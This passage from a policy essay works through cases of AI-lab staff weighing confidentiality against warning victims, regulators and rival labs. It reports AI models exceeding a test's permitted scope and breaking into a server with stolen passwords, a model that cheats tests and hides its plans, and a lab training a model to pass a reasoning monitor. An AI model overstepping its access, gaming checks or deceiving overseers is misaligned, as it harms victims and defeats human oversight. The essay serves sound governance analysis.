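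As in the Medicare breach, the lab can warn the victim while revealing hardly any secrets. The warning only needs to include which server the model entered, when, and which passwords to change. The victim's need to protect itself should therefore take priority over confidentiality, and the lab should send a first warning within 24 hours of noticing the break-in, even if it cannot yet explain the cause.

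The same applies when an outside assessor is the first to notice. On 3 August the UK AI Security Institute told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another lab had in some cases gone beyond the permitted scope of a test that began on 25 July. OpenAI has since said it wants clearer procedures for notification and escalation. Contracts for such tests should name a person at each organisation who can receive a warning at night or on a weekend.

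If the executives still refuse, the engineer should go to the lab's board or a government authority. Using stolen passwords is at least a suspected violation of law, so the law protects the engineer much better for reporting it in confidence to a federal cybersecurity or law enforcement agency than for calling the victim company. The agency can then warn the company.

People can reasonably disagree about whether the engineer may call the victim company directly if no authority responds. I.T. staff there could stop the damage within the hour, but the engineer might misread the records or disturb a police investigation. The case for calling is strongest when the model still has access. Even then, the engineer should say only what the company needs to shut the model out, and should know that the law may not protect an employee who makes the call.

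### Case 4: talks with rival labs about architecture

A researcher is helping several labs agree not to build models whose reasoning nobody can monitor. A scientist at a rival lab asks how the researcher's lab is designing its next model, to help define which models the agreement would rule out. Executives support the talks but have not discussed what the researcher may reveal.

In vulnerability disclosure, the closest precedent for sharing secrets between rival labs is the embargo on Meltdown and Spectre. Competing chipmakers shared a secret for months because they all had to repair the same flaw. But advice on confidential consultation warns against advisers with opposing loyalties, which every scientist at a rival lab has. Classified review suggests putting a neutral expert between the labs, who could turn their secrets into a test that everyone can use, as the NNSA did with nuclear information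 for Anthropic.

Competition law creates a separate problem that an NDA can't solve. Rivals that exchange future product plans, or agree to limit what they develop, may break the law in the United States and the EU. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement between labs may be illegal even if, unlike the carmakers', it is meant to make products safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the US Supreme Court rejected the argument that a ban on competitive bidding was lawful because competition would endanger the public.

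The researcher should decline to describe the architecture, because the rival labs don't need the details of the design. The labs could instead agree on a required result, for example that a monitor must catch at least 95% of planted misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. An outside assessor could test each model and tell the other labs only whether it passed. A competition lawyer should approve the agenda before the next meeting. American companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement.

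A limit on results can also fail, because a lab might train a model to pass the test while the model's reasoning becomes less informative elsewhere. The assessor may need to study the architecture to notice this, which is another reason to share its details with the assessor but not with competitors.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a joint standards body without government oversight by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body could give these talks written rules and a neutral staff, but it could also help the largest labs set standards that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet.

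People still dispute whether labs should agree to limit architectures at all. Supporters fear that a lab that holds back alone will fall behind the others. Opponents fear a cartel, or think a design that is harder to monitor may be safer in other ways. A researcher can't settle this dispute by sharing more than the lab has approved.

### Case 5: a refused request before a dangerous release

The researcher asks to show METR the results on the cheating model. The manager refuses, and the lab still plans to release the model in three weeks. The researcher works in California, is covered by the state's AI safety law, and reasonably believes the release could lead to a catastrophe.

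If the lab had the duties above, the researcher could use the three weeks like this:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| **1** | The researcher asks the manager for permission and contacts an independent lawyer |
| **3** | The manager refuses and gives reasons; the researcher appeals |
| **6** | The reviewer refuses too; the researcher writes to the board's safety committee |
| **10** | The committee has not acted; the researcher reports the test results to the state Attorney General or a federal agency |
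| **21** | The lab releases the model, unless someone has stopped it |

The authority would have only 11 days, but that may be enough time to question the lab. The researcher does not have to finish the internal steps first and could report to the Attorney General on day 1.

AIWI advises employees to see a lawyer before they escalate a serious concern internally. It cites research finding that over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. This figure does not show that internal reporting is more dangerous than going to the government. If 95% of whistleblowers report internally first, they would account for most of the cases even if their individual risk were lower. AIWI's advice is still sensible, because a lawyer can make sure the first written report meets the conditions for legal protection.

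The three practices conflict most when the authority does nothing. A security researcher outside the lab would publish when the deadline passed. A lawyer would normally keep the client's secret, though the American Bar Association's rules allow disclosure to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. An official with a clearance could go to an inspector general or to Congress, but not to the press. "Right to Warn" would protect public disclosure once other processes had failed.

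As long as an authority can still act, the researcher should report to it confidentially rather than go to the press. Unlike a newspaper reader, an official can demand the training records, ask other experts and find out if the researcher is wrong. The report should begin with the test results and leave out the training method unless the official asks for it.

Reasonable people disagree about whether the researcher should then go public. The argument for it is that a catastrophe can't be undone and a secret is worth much less than the lives at risk. The argument against it is that the researcher still hasn't had an expert's opinion, colleagues with the same evidence may have good reasons for staying silent (the unilateralist's curse), and frequent disclosures would lead labs to hide test results from their own safety staff. The likelihood and severity of the harm should matter more than the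 lab's misconduct. Publishing might be justified if the model has helped make a pathogen in repeated tests and the lab has refused to address it, but not if the researcher has only a vague fear that the model may be deceptive.

Even then, the researcher could warn people without publishing most of the secrets. They could say, "The lab's tests show that this model hides its plans, and the lab is releasing it anyway." Customers and regulators would then know what to ask about. The warning would still break the confidentiality agreement, and the researcher would probably lose their job, but it would not give a competitor the training method or help anyone misuse the model.
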